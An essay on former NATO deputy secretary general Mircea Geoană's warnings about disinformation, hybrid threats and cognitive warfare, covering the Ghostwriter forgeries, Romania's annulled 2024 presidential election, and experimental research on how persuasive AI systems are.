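# Mircea Geoană on AI-enabled disinformation, hybrid threats and cognitive warfare

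## Geoană's role at NATO and the meaning of hybrid and cognitive warfare

Mircea Geoană is a Romanian diplomat and politician who served as Deputy Secretary General of NATO from 2019 to September 2024. He was previously Romania's ambassador in Washington from 1996 to 2000 and its foreign minister from 2000 to 2004, while the country secured its entry into NATO. He later led the Social Democratic Party, presided over the Senate, and lost the 2009 presidential election by less than one percentage point. At NATO he chaired the Innovation Board. According to the Aspen Security Forum's biography, *Mircea Geoană*, he also helped create DIANA, an accelerator for defence technology, and the NATO Innovation Fund. He resigned to run for president of Romania as an independent in November 2024, and came sixth. Throughout his time as deputy he warned that Russia and other states use disinformation and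 cyberattacks to weaken allied societies from within.

### What a deputy secretary general can do

The deputy secretary general has a large platform but little power. NATO decides by consensus in the North Atlantic Council, where any member government's representative can block a decision. The secretary general chairs the council, and the deputy stands in when the secretary general is away. A deputy can explain policy that the allies have already agreed, bring together officials, scientists and companies, and promote a theme by repeating it in speeches. He cannot commit a member state to spend money or regulate a social media company. He also cannot declare that a disinformation campaign falls under Article 5, the clause of NATO's founding treaty that treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all.

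Readers of Geoană's speeches have to separate NATO's agreed policy from his own emphasis. Both appear in his signed foreword to Gill and Goolsby's *COVID-19 Disinformation* (2022), a collection by researchers in NATO's science network. He repeats agreed policy when he writes that resilience needs the whole of society; in their 2022 Strategic Concept, the allies call resilience critical to all of NATO's core tasks. He also calls the rise of China the biggest change in world affairs in decades, "or probably centuries", but that is his own view, and the allies have never agreed on such a sweeping claim.

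### The charge that he campaigned from the post

From 2023 the Romanian news site G4Media accused Geoană of using his NATO office to prepare his run for president, most fully in the opinion piece *A little deception with NATO's Consent*. By the piece's count, he visited Romania as a NATO official 18 times in one year and made only two visits to other countries on the alliance's eastern flank, one each to Lithuania and Bulgaria. He had also hired a communications team that worked only in Romania. The site argued that he was breaking NATO's code of conduct, which forbids staff to use their position improperly to secure a future job.

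G4Media's *Mircea Geoană in the Era of Great Transformation* describes a speech to cadets at the Land Forces Academy in Sibiu. Geoană asked how ready the Romanian state was for the greatest transformation in human history, and offered his own career as encouragement. In 2024, G4Media's *Mircea Geoană* reported that he had planned to resign after NATO's Washington summit if Romania voted in September, but changed the plan once the authorities set the election for November.

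A NATO official who would not be named said that Geoană travels regularly to represent the alliance, and that NATO pays for his official visits while he pays for private ones. The official listed a dozen countries, including Denmark, Germany, Israel and the United States, so the lopsided count holds for the eastern flank but not for his travel as a whole. NATO twice declined to tell G4Media how many trips he made to each country or what they cost. The official also did not address the main complaint, which G4Media also made in a news report, that he combined official business and campaigning on the same trip.

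No direct reply from Geoană to the charge has been found, though he may have given one. He did discuss the candidacy, telling a local newspaper in Sibiu, "I'm not saying I'm not interested." In February 2024 he said on television that the Social Democrats' leader, Marcel Ciolacu, and others had come to his office to propose that he run as an independent with the party's backing, according to Romania Insider's *NATO's Deputy Secretary General Geoană claims Romanian Social Democrats invited him* (2024).

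The case comes largely from one outlet, much of it in openly hostile commentary, and a count of visits cannot establish a motive. But he did run, so it seems fair to read what he told Romanian audiences from 2023 onwards as the words of a probable candidate as well as a NATO official. This caution applies much less to earlier statements made elsewhere, such as his opening speech to a seminar in Kuwait on disinformation, which NATO (2021) published.

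### Disinformation, hybrid threats and cognitive warfare

Disinformation is false or misleading information spread to deceive. A person who passes on a falsehood in good faith is spreading misinformation. NATO uses the wider term "hostile information activities" for foreign actors' efforts to manipulate publics, whether or not the material is false. A hybrid threat is a coordinated mix of means such as cyberattacks, disinformation, sabotage and economic pressure, usually kept below the level of open war. Cognitive warfare is any activity meant to change how people perceive, reason and decide, though its exact scope is disputed.

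An attack on a power grid shows how hybrid attacks, disinformation and cognitive warfare differ. The example comes from *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Tanna Krewson, the architect of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept, and Peter Clarke, a main author of NATO's doctrine on strategic communications. A hostile state cuts the power by breaking into the network's computers, working through proxies on the ground and applying economic pressure. The attack is hybrid because it combines these methods. If the attacker also invents a story that ministers kept the power on in their own homes, that story is disinformation. These actions are cognitive warfare if the attacker wanted people to stop trusting their government to keep the lights on, but not if it only wanted to shut down the grid.

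An attacker can wage cognitive warfare without lying. EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, describes Russia's violations of Polish, Romanian and Estonian airspace as a "cognitive trap". Either a weak or a strong response may invite more recklessness, and public anxiety about war deepens in both cases.

### NATO's account of cognitive warfare

NATO's research and planning staffs developed the idea of cognitive warfare. In 2020 the innovation hub of Allied Command Transformation, the command that prepares the alliance for future wars, began to explore it and suggested that NATO add a "human domain" to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. NATO has not done so. In 2022 its science board made cognitive warfare a research priority. By April 2025 twenty research activities involving more than 200 experts were planned, under way or complete, according to the NATO Science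 & Technology Organization's *Cognitive Warfare*, the Chief Scientist's report of 2025. The alliance has since approved the formal concept that Krewson designed.

That report and an article by Krewson are the fullest public explanations, and both carry a notice that they do not represent NATO's official position. Krewson (2025), in *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon*, defines cognitive warfare as the deliberate targeting of human and machine cognition to influence what people think, feel and do. It can use any means, in peace or in war. Its aims include obscuring the truth and paralysing decisions.

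Krewson's leading case is the chemical attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, in August 2013. President Obama had called the use of such weapons a red line. Russian media, diplomats and networks of fake accounts then flooded the debate with suggestions that the rebels might have staged the attack or that the footage might be false. Washington hesitated and accepted a deal that Russia had brokered. Krewson attributes the hesitation to the Russian campaign, but the case does not establish this. The British parliament had voted against joining the strikes, the US Congress was reluctant, and Krewson's own account mentions lingering mistrust from the false claims about Iraqi weapons. Russia may have added to the doubt, but nobody has shown how much.

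The Chief Scientist's report sorts the effects into three levels: a person's attitudes and decisions, trust and polarisation between groups, and a whole society's attachment to democratic rule. The military concern is the cycle in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts. If an adversary corrupts one of the early steps, the decision goes wrong without a shot being fired. The report also argues that older military terms are too narrow. Psychological operations, or PsyOps, are planned activities that aim to influence approved audiences for specific objectives. Cognitive warfare may have no particular audience, and those who wage it may not know what behaviour will result. They may simply want chaos below the threshold of armed conflict.

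Cognitive warfare differs from hybrid warfare in its purpose. Krewson describes hybrid warfare as combining several instruments of power, including information, and defines cognitive warfare by its target. In Small Wars Journal, Krewson and Clarke give the example of a commander who destroys a bridge to cut a supply route. The attack may also shake the population's faith in its government, but that is a by-product. If the commander instead chose the bridge for what its loss would mean to the population, the commander would be fighting in the cognitive dimension.

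The distinction is clear on paper but hard to apply, because anyone can see that a bridge has been destroyed but only the attacker knows why it was chosen. It also fits poorly with the Chief Scientist's report. If cognitive warfare can go ahead without a definite audience or a foreseen result, a test based on the attacker's primary purpose will often be difficult to use.

### Does the term name anything new?

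Matt Armstrong, a writer on information and foreign policy, argues in *Cognitive Warfare Fails the Cognitive Test* (2026) that the term "cognitive warfare" suggests an evolution in warfare that never happened, and that this kind of non-military aggression was already familiar at the start of the Cold War. He was answering the strategist Frank Hoffman, who takes the idea more seriously. In the version on Armstrong's site, Hoffman grants that cognitive warfare is "not new" but points to technologies that extend its reach, and he admits to being "less enthralled" with the word "warfare".

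Others object that promoters of cognitive warfare cannot agree on what kind of thing it is. Krewson and Clarke insist that it is the contest itself, like submarine warfare, and that propaganda and PsyOps are only instruments within it, as torpedoes are in submarine warfare. Yet a year earlier, Krewson's article defined it as deliberate targeting, which is something a person or a state does. *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, on the blog 360isr, objects that the core of NATO's definition, "the fight for cognitive superiority", states a goal without defining anything, and cites a 2024 journal analysis of the same concept that classed cognitive warfare as a tactic. A writer in Small Wars Journal concedes that critics who call it "old wine in a new bottle" are correct, but thinks they miss the point. The writer argues for a tighter definition, because one that covers both a Roman general's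 rumours and a Cold War disinformation campaign is of no use to a planner.

The defenders' best points concern biology, timing and exhaustion. James Giordano, who worked on NATO's first studies of the subject from 2018, denies that cognitive warfare is just PsyOps "with better tools". Giordano (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, adds a biological level, at which an attacker uses neuroscience to alter the brain's capacity to think before any message arrives. Krewson imagines an adversary who reads data from a person's smartwatch and sends a message when that person is most stressed. Pîrlogeanu (2026), in *The Mechanism of Cognitive Warfare*, argues that the damage comes from exhaustion, as repeated threat signals wear down a population's judgment without changing what it believes.

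Krewson's smartwatch example is explicitly about the future, and Giordano describes what such techniques could do but cites no attack that used them. Pîrlogeanu's argument is more relevant to the present, because an experiment that measures only changes of opinion would miss that kind of harm. The idea is old, though, and people in the 1930s called it a war of nerves.

The older terms also cover more than the defenders allow. The Chief Scientist's definition of PsyOps covers communication "and other means", so it includes more than messages. Krewson and Clarke acknowledge that information operations, the military function that coordinates such activities, is already responsible for cognitive effects across everything a force does. They want clearer authority for that function, a trained profession, and plans that begin with the intended effect on people's minds. These may be good reasons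 to reorganise a staff, but they don't show that a new kind of war has appeared. Armstrong has the stronger argument on the historical question, and Krewson partly agrees, conceding that cognitive warfare is not new and basing the case on the speed and reach of technology.

### Geoană's own vocabulary

Geoană does not seem to have used the term "cognitive warfare". Searches in English and Romanian found no instance of him using it or "război cognitiv", the Romanian equivalent given in *The Cognitive Component of the Russian Federation's War Against Ukraine*, an article in a Romanian military journal. A long transcript may still contain a passing use.

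Geoană comes closest to using the phrase "cognitive warfare" in the 2022 foreword, where he lists "the information or cognitive sphere" after sea, land, air, cyber and space, although the book's second chapter has "Cognitive Warfare" in its title. NATO's (2022) notice announcing the book opens with the words "cognitive conflict", but those are the notice writer's words, and the remarks it quotes from Geoană are about disinformation.

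Geoană's own term is "hybrid". Moldova 1's *NATO* reported that, on a visit to Moldova, he accused Russia of using the whole arsenal of hybrid warfare against the country, from energy and cyberattacks to disinformation. Cognitive warfare is a concept of NATO's scientists and planners, and Geoană's speeches overlap with it on the subject of trust. He argues in the foreword to Gill and Goolsby that hostile activities target citizens' confidence in democratic institutions, and the Chief Scientist's report describes a similar threat to trust within groups and societies. The foreword does not discuss the brain science or the targeting of machines.

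## How Geoană describes the threat

Geoană gave his fullest account of how disinformation affects an alliance when he opened the Kuwait seminar on 16 November 2021, three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He warned about "hostile information activities, including disinformation", and argued that they weaken NATO's ability to make decisions and therefore to act (Geoană, 2021).

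### From grievance to indecision

Geoană said in the speech that foreign governments and other groups use issues people have good reason to care about to polarise society and weaken trust in its institutions. His examples were democratic governance, immigration policy and human rights, all of which he said Russia and China had exploited. The attackers aim to create ambiguity and confusion, which make it harder for NATO to reach decisions. He said such activity also gradually erodes a country's resilience to shocks of any kind.

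Geoană's argument starts from real grievances, so he does not blame foreigners for all of a society's quarrels. He had made a similar point at an online Warsaw Security Forum event in November 2020, when he remarked on "how fragile we are to disinformation and fake news" in his own part of Europe. He also mentioned people's discontent with how capitalism and representative democracy work for them, and said it was not for NATO to solve that.

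Geoană's argument depends mostly on the link between public distrust and NATO's decisions, which he explained least. Because NATO decides by consensus, an attacker needs to sway only one government. Officials in a crisis might not know which reports to believe, or voters might turn against a deployment and push their government to block it. Geoană did not say which he had in mind. He mostly described what attackers want, which is easier to show than what they achieve, and he gave no example of a decision that disinformation had delayed. He came closest on arms control, where he said sustained campaigns had disrupted "multilateral and confidence-building measures", but he named no case.

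Much of this is NATO's standard position. NATO (2025) defines information threats as harmful, coordinated activities meant to create confusion, deepen divisions, destabilise societies and ultimately weaken the alliance. The definition does not mention genuine grievances, so the emphasis on them may be Geoană's own.

Geoană told the seminar that NATO had faced disinformation since its founding, but that it had grown in sophistication, intensity and scale. He cited Russian campaigns around the American and French elections, dating both to 2016, although France voted in 2017. He also stressed its speed, saying that one damaging item can reach millions of people "at the click of a button". At a strategic communications conference in Riga on 6 May, Geoană (2021) had said that adversaries use tools to which open societies are more exposed, because democracies do not turn off the internet or shut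 down Twitter when they dislike something.

### The campaign against the battlegroups

His examples come mainly from the Riga speech. He said the pandemic had "turbocharged" existing trends, and he listed disinformation about the origins of the coronavirus, cyberattacks on hospitals and online spying on vaccine researchers. He saw all this as part of a contest over whether open societies or strongman regimes govern better. He also said that in 2020 a coordinated disinformation campaign had targeted the multinational battlegroups that NATO has stationed in Latvia, Lithuania and Poland since 2017, "to sow discord within the Alliance".

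The best-documented case, in Lithuania, centred on a forged letter in which NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, told Lithuania's defence minister that the troops would leave because of COVID-19. According to NATO's July 2020 report, which Geoană recommended to his audience in Kuwait, the operation began with two blog posts, one in Lithuanian and one in English. They gave different false details about the virus's local effects.

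*Fact-checker’s identity stolen to spread disinfo about NATO and COVID-19* (2020), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, traces how the forgers spread the letter. They set up a blog in the name of Vilius Petkauskas, a real journalist and fact-checker at the Lithuanian news site 15min.lt. They copied eight of his genuine articles onto it and seem to have backdated them, because the blog's source code filed them under April 2020. Articles in his name on two fringe websites, OpEdNews and The Duran, then spread the letter. NATO's report adds that someone altered a video of a Stoltenberg press conference to make it seem entirely about the troops in Lithuania. The forgers also emailed the letter to NATO headquarters, Lithuanian media and government offices from fake official addresses.

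The letter was in poor English, and its signature was identical to one available on the internet. The Lithuanian defence ministry exposed it the same day, but the story lingered. The Baltic Word, another fringe site, quoted the ministry's denial and then speculated that the withdrawal might be real. The Russian state outlet RT adapted a German newspaper article about the affair without telling readers that the letter was fake. NATO put the number of shares at under 200, and DFRLab also found little engagement on social media. DFRLab is outside NATO, but its account is not wholly independent because the Lithuanian armed forces' communications department supplied material for its article.

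*‘Ghostwriter’ Influence Campaign*, a report by the cybersecurity company Mandiant, covers all three countries. In Latvia, the forgers invented a quotation in which the battlegroup's commander admitted that 21 soldiers had the virus. In Poland, someone broke into the website of the War Studies Academy and posted a letter in which its commander seemed to urge Polish troops to fight "the American Occupation". The letter attacked American troops and an American-led exercise, so Geoană was simplifying when he called the battlegroup there a target.

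Mandiant linked these operations to eleven others since 2017 and called the campaign Ghostwriter. It found that the stories served Russian security interests, but it did not say who was responsible. On the day Geoană spoke in Kuwait, the company published *UNC1151 Assessed with High Confidence to have Links to Belarus* (Roncone, Wahlstrom and colleagues, 2021), which traced the hackers who supported Ghostwriter to Minsk. The operations had focused on Lithuania, Latvia and Poland, which border Belarus, and had almost completely left out Estonia, which does not. Roncone and colleagues concluded with moderate confidence that Belarus was at least partly responsible. They had no direct evidence of Russian involvement but could not rule it out.

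In Riga, Geoană did not say who was behind the battlegroup campaign. In Kuwait, he said that NATO's July 2020 report gave examples of "Russian and Chinese disinformation attacks". The battlegroup cases are among the report's main examples, and that description of them now looks incomplete at best.

The Lithuanian operation was a deliberate attempt to make the allies distrust one another, which supports what Geoană said about the attackers' aims. But it does not support the claim that such efforts weaken NATO's ability to act, since the troops stayed and hardly anyone read the story. Share counts are an imperfect measure because the forgers also wrote directly to officials and editors. Misleading one minister could matter more than misleading thousands of readers, but the ministry was not fooled.

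### After the invasion of Ukraine

After February 2022 Geoană increasingly presented disinformation as one weapon among many. Geoană (2022) told a NATO technology conference on 25 October that Russia had acted more and more aggressively since 2014, with cyberattacks, assassinations on allied soil, election interference and "massive disinformation campaigns". In April 2023 he saw no military threat to the allies but said they already faced cyberattacks, disinformation and manipulation of public opinion, according to Agerpres' *NATO's Geoana, at Multinational Brigade South East in Craiova*. In undated remarks on Nordot, a news platform, he said Russia had no intention or capability to attack a NATO country, and added sabotage and killings to the list.

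He also warned of interference in particular elections. MIA's *NATO Deputy Secretary General expresses concern ahead of elections in North Macedonia* (2024) reported one such warning in February, and European Pravda's *NATO Deputy Secretary General anticipates surge in Russian cyberattacks and disinformation* (2024) reported another in April, about the European elections.

He still made the older argument in September 2022, when he welcomed Gill and Goolsby's book and repeated almost word for word what he had said in Riga about COVID-19, distrust and science, as NATO reported.

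The change is clearest in Geoană's (2024) speech on cyber defence in The Hague on 17 May, where he described attacks on machines rather than the harm through people's beliefs he had described in Kuwait. He said hackers had "burrowed deep" into telecommunications, energy and water systems and might be able to cause havoc whenever they chose. American, British and Canadian agencies had warned that groups linked to Russian military intelligence were targeting infrastructure, including water plants in Texas and Indiana. A sustained attack on a European port would have disrupted supply chains across the continent if it had succeeded.

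Geoană cited Ukraine as evidence that such attacks can accompany an invasion. On the day Russian troops crossed the border, an attack on a satellite network knocked out Ukrainian communications. Other attackers wiped data belonging to the government, businesses and energy companies, and targeted transport networks. Geoană said the same things were happening to Moldova, which was months away from a referendum and a presidential election. He told the conference that "there is no peace in cyberspace" because no line separates peacetime, crisis and conflict there.

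The speeches differ partly because a cyber conference and a disinformation seminar call for different material. He also kept the political theme, describing the target of cyberattacks as "in essence, our democracy". But he seems to have taken Russian cyber power more seriously as the war went on. At the Hudson Institute in Washington in May 2022, Geoană said of cyber that "we have not seen that well integrated in Russia", apparently meaning in its military campaign. By 2024 he was citing the war as an example of how dangerous cyberattacks can be.

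### Article 5

Geoană said in The Hague that "cyber activities, or the culmination of cyber activities" can trigger Article 5. He probably meant "accumulation" rather than "culmination". The allies had agreed in their 2022 Strategic Concept that a single cyberattack or a cumulative set of them could reach the level of an armed attack.

Geoană had already said at the Munich Security Conference in February 2022, days before Russia invaded Ukraine, that a "massive cyber attack" on one NATO member could trigger Article 5, according to GZERO Media's *Russian cyber attack could trigger NATO’s Article 5*. He said this followed from NATO's decision to treat cyberspace as an operational domain.

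He does not seem to have applied the threshold to disinformation. He did not mention disinformation in The Hague, or Article 5 in Kuwait, where disinformation was his whole subject. But NATO counts disinformation as a hybrid method, and its Strategic Concept allows that hybrid operations could amount to an armed attack. A campaign that combined sabotage, hacking and false stories might qualify, though it is much harder to see how false stories alone could.

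In July 2025, a writer in Small Wars Journal asked whether it counts as an attack when Russian psychological operations and manipulated algorithms nearly install a pro-Moscow president in Bucharest. The writer argued that hybrid attackers deliberately exploit this uncertainty. But there is a good reason to treat cyberattacks and disinformation differently. Engineers can establish what a cyberattack has done to a port, and ministers can compare the damage with that of a bomb. A false story does its harm through what people then believe and choose, and a democracy normally has to respect the choices people make in an election.

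### What AI adds

Geoană often spoke about AI but rarely connected it with disinformation. His most explicit statement came early. On 28 September Geoană (2020) told an online forum on AI that authoritarian regimes "misuse and abuse new technologies, including AI" to destabilise the allies and interfere with their democratic life. He said NATO had to defend its citizens against "algorithms and bots" as well as bullets and bombs. He did not explain what the algorithms do or why AI makes manipulation more effective.

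A year later he listed disinformation and AI as separate dangers, the second being that the allies might lose the race to develop AI. Geoană (2021) told a Bulgarian conference on AI and cybersecurity on 27 September that sophisticated cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns threaten economies, societies and democracies. He then said that China and Russia were racing to develop new technologies, including AI, autonomous systems and hypersonic weapons.

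He drew the same division at the Warsaw event in November 2020 and again in October 2022, when he said that China was investing vast sums in AI to dominate the near future. In Riga, the moderator asked how societies could build resilience while technology changed so fast. Geoană talked about NATO's planned AI strategy and the private companies that now lead innovation.

When he did describe harm from AI, he either meant something other than disinformation or spoke in general terms. Shortly before the June 2021 summit, he said in an interview published by NATO that authoritarian regimes abuse new technologies to control their own populations. On 22 May Geoană (2023) told NATO's Parliamentary Assembly that AI, quantum computing and biotechnology could "pose great risks for freedom", but he did not say what the risks were. At a conference on responsible innovation that November, he again warned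 of unspecified risks to security, as NATO (2023) reported.

In a video message to an April conference in Chișinău, Geoană said Moldova must use AI tools to counter propaganda and fake news from Moscow, according to Radio Moldova.

Searches of his speeches and interviews from 2020 to 2024 found no claim that AI makes disinformation cheaper, more plentiful or better targeted, and no warning about deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). His remark about the click of a button was about how fast any message travels online. Many of these speeches predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which may explain why he said so little at first, but his later statements are no more specific. In mid-2024, while he was still in office, an opinion piece in the Kyiv Independent was more specific, arguing that AI lets hostile actors make and spread deepfakes and similar material "at unprecedented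 speed and scale".

The battlegroup campaign did not depend on AI either. The forgers relied on hacked websites, invented writers and fake email addresses, and Mandiant found that social media was not one of their main channels. A language model could have corrected the English in the Stoltenberg letter and produced the supporting articles in several languages for very little money, but it is much less certain that more people would have believed them.

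## Whether AI and disinformation change beliefs and votes

In April 2024, seven months before he stood for president of Romania, Geoană told the Romanian news channel Digi24 to expect Russian disinformation and cyberattacks in that year's European elections. He was more pessimistic about Romania's presidential election. "I don't even want to think about what might happen," he said, according to European Pravda, and he predicted attempts to stop pro-Western forces from winning and to bring someone more convenient to power.

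### The warning and the result

In the same interview, he said Russia "and others" wanted to encourage politicians who are "not necessarily pro-Russian, but are anti-Western", according to Kyiv Post. He cited Moldova as an example of what Russia's hybrid operations look like. He was also worried about a poll in which 56% of Romanians doubted that the elections would be free and fair. Neither outlet's account of the interview mentions AI.

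Geoană declined to judge Romania's parties. But he sounded more like an independent candidate than a NATO official when he said he hoped people would vote in large numbers so that "the political oligarchy" did not appoint the next president.

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent, unexpectedly won the first round with 23% of the vote. Elena Lasconi of the Save Romania Union came second with 19%, and Geoană came sixth with 6.32%. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election and ordered Romania to rerun it from the start.

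Geoană had been right about the election and roughly right about the kind of candidate who would win it. Harward (2024), in *Likely Kremlin-Backed Election Interference Against Romania Threatens Bucharest's Continued Support for Ukraine*, described Georgescu as both pro-Russian and anti-Western. But Geoană's forecast was very general. He named no candidate or platform, and he gave similar warnings about other countries' elections that year, so one of them was likely to come shortly before an upset.

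No comment by Geoană on the annulment has turned up, from that December or since, though as a defeated candidate he very probably made one. So it is unclear whether he thinks the episode proved him right.

In October 2024 rival candidates accused Geoană himself of manipulation. They claimed that he had met Tal Hanan, an Israeli whom journalists had accused of selling election manipulation, and that he benefited from a troll farm, an operation that runs fake accounts. Both claims remain unproven, and no official finding is known to support either.

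### What the court decided

*Replica lui Nicușor Dan la raportul AUR privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (Coșlea, 2026) reports a statement in which Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election in May 2025, summarised the court's three grounds. The first was that opaque financing and the opaque use of social media algorithms gave one candidate a substantial advantage in online exposure. The second was that election advertising without the legally required labels also gave the candidate such an advantage. The third was that a candidate flagrantly broke the campaign finance law by declaring no spending despite heavy media exposure. Dan did not name the candidate, but he plainly meant Georgescu.

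The list does not include foreign interference. Pușcaș (2026) reported in *Administrația Prezidențială răspunde raportului AUR privind anularea alegerilor din 2024* that the presidency stated outright that the ruling did not rest on foreign interference. Nitu (2026) reported in *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* that Dan repeated the point three days later. Readers abroad had often been given a different explanation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Romania’s Electoral Crisis* (2024), for example, attributed the annulment to "confirmed foreign interference".

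The annulment doesn't establish that Russia ran the campaign or that the campaign worked, because its grounds concern money and visibility. A court can find that a candidate hid his spending without knowing who paid, and that he had an unfair advantage in exposure without showing that any voter changed their mind.

### Russia's part and AI's

The evidence about Russia comes mostly from intelligence services, TikTok and journalists. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, Romania's foreign intelligence service called the country a priority target for Russian "hostile actions" and said Russia had set up large groups of linked social media channels that pushed far-right material favourable to Moscow. According to TikTok, one network of accounts aimed at Romanians and Moldovans was affiliated with Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The Romanian investigative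 site Snoop reported that AdNow, an advertising company with reported ties to the Kremlin, had directed at least two million euros to the Romanian far right between 2016 and 2024.

All this makes it very likely that Russia was trying to influence Romanian politics, but it is much harder to show that Russia produced Georgescu's lead. Harward, writing on the day of the annulment, attributed the lead to "likely" Russian interference and an effective TikTok campaign. Dan went further, saying he was 100% sure that an important part of Georgescu's campaign was directed from Moscow, according to headlines collected by Informat.ro. But he also said that the authorities did not know which company had devised the strategy and knew extremely little about the money. Unless Dan has seen intelligence that remains secret, it is hard to see how he could be certain who directed the campaign without knowing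 who planned it or paid for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) was more careful, judging Russian meddling in Romania "far harder to isolate from organic political dynamics" than in some other countries.

Officials were more definite about the rerun. Two days before the May 2025 vote, the telecoms regulator ANCOM announced that it had found a network of cloned websites imitating the government, the health ministry and major broadcasters, and linked the network to Russia (Luca, 2025, *ANCOM confirmă, Federația Rusă se implică în alegerile din România*). The method resembles the forgeries against the NATO battlegroups. The finding is not evidence about TikTok in 2024, and the pro-Western candidate still won the rerun.

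AI's known role in the 2024 campaign is small. The Institute for the Study of War mentions AI-generated content as part of a general method that operations use to exploit weaknesses in target states, not as a finding about particular Romanian videos. Dan's summary of the ruling doesn't mention AI-generated content.

It does mention algorithms. A platform's recommendation algorithm, which is AI in a broad sense, chooses what each user sees. Coordinated accounts can exploit it by liking, sharing and commenting on the same videos, because the algorithm may treat this activity as real interest and show the videos to more people. Geoană's 2020 remark about "algorithms and bots" fits this kind of manipulation better than a warning about deepfakes would have.

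### The case against the annulment

AUR, a nationalist opposition party, has made the fullest case against the annulment. Its leader, George Simion, and the deputy Laura Gherasim presented a report of more than 430 pages on 23 November 2026, according to *AUR prezintă raportul privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (Antipa, 2026). Gherasim chairs the lower house's committee on abuses, and AUR describes the document as a parliamentary report.

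The report argues that the election law requires proven fraud and that the judges had only intelligence notes. Antena 3 CNN's *Ce scrie în raportul AUR despre alegeri* (2026) sets out its main points:

- The notes gave a figure of 25,000 accounts without a source, and TikTok said in writing that the figure was unproven.
- None of the documents identified who was behind any operation.
- The judges exercised a power that they had given themselves by interpreting the law.

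Gherasim added in AUR's *Comunicat de presă* (2026) that the court had no evidence of fraud that could have changed the order of the candidates for the second round.

AUR also argues that people blamed Russia because the accusation worked as a "common language" for several interests, according to Cristescu (2026), in *Raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor*. It says the governing parties had no candidate in the run-off and that there was also a geopolitical interest at the European level. This gives some people a reason to welcome an annulment, but it isn't evidence that they arranged one.

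The presidency replied that the report contained no new legal arguments and that the court was entitled to annul the whole election on its own initiative. But Pușcaș reported that the presidency also admitted that the judges had incomplete evidence at the time and that the electoral law did not fully protect the right to a defence. AUR took this as a confession. Gherasim argued that the presidency was confusing the court's reasons for annulling the election with its power to do so.

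Tolontan (2026) replied to AUR in the press with *Raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor*, pointing out that some of the information the party cites most often comes from journalists' investigations.

AUR's case is strongest on procedure, where the presidency has conceded a good deal, and weaker on Russia. One of its deputies acknowledged, in AUR's *Comunicat de presă* (2026) of 23 November, that the report was prepared without access to classified information or to all the tools of a full inquiry. The report can therefore show that the published evidence was thin, but not that there was no Russian operation.

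Gherasim's test is also very demanding, because nobody can count the votes that an online campaign changed. If a court had to show that hidden money or fake accounts changed the order of the candidates, it could almost never annul an election over them. But a looser test lets judges cancel millions of votes on incomplete evidence, which is at least as serious a risk. Dan promised his own report on the annulment, which might settle some of the factual questions. Almost two years after the election, it had no publication date, according to Antena 3 CNN.

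Some critics of the annulment do not support Georgescu. A.M. Press' *Elena Lasconi critică anularea prezidențialelor din 2024* (2026) reported that Lasconi, who lost her place in the run-off, criticised the annulment on its second anniversary. In April 2025 a judge at the Ploiești Court of Appeal annulled the Constitutional Court's ruling, according to EDMO (2025), a European network that monitors disinformation. The rerun still went ahead the next month.

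### What experiments on AI persuasion found

Unlike the Romanian evidence, experiments can show how many people change their minds, because researchers randomly choose who encounters a persuader.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with either an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

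The human persuaders had every encouragement. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them, along with every other group, as the results from Hackenburg and colleagues show:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
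| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then produced a shift of 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI's.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making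 things up.

This is the best evidence for a danger Geoană did not describe. Someone spreading disinformation can use AI to produce more claims than any human could, and false claims seem to be almost as persuasive as true ones.

AI could also change behaviour. In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Relative to the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while professional canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity raised them by 6.6 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that success in changing attitudes does not reliably predict success in changing behaviour.

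When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

In an American experiment led by Lin, talking to a chatbot for about six minutes moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100, PsyPost reported. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

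### From an experiment to an election

None of these results can be used to estimate how many votes persuasion won for Georgescu. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it, since a message has to reach voters before it can persuade them. Experimenters get people to receive the message by paying them to sit through a conversation, while a foreign campaign has to compete for their attention.

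In Romania, the dispute is almost entirely about exposure. The court objected to how widely voters saw one candidate and did not need to decide whether his videos were convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. An operator with mediocre videos and a very large audience could therefore have more influence than one with a highly persuasive chatbot and few users.

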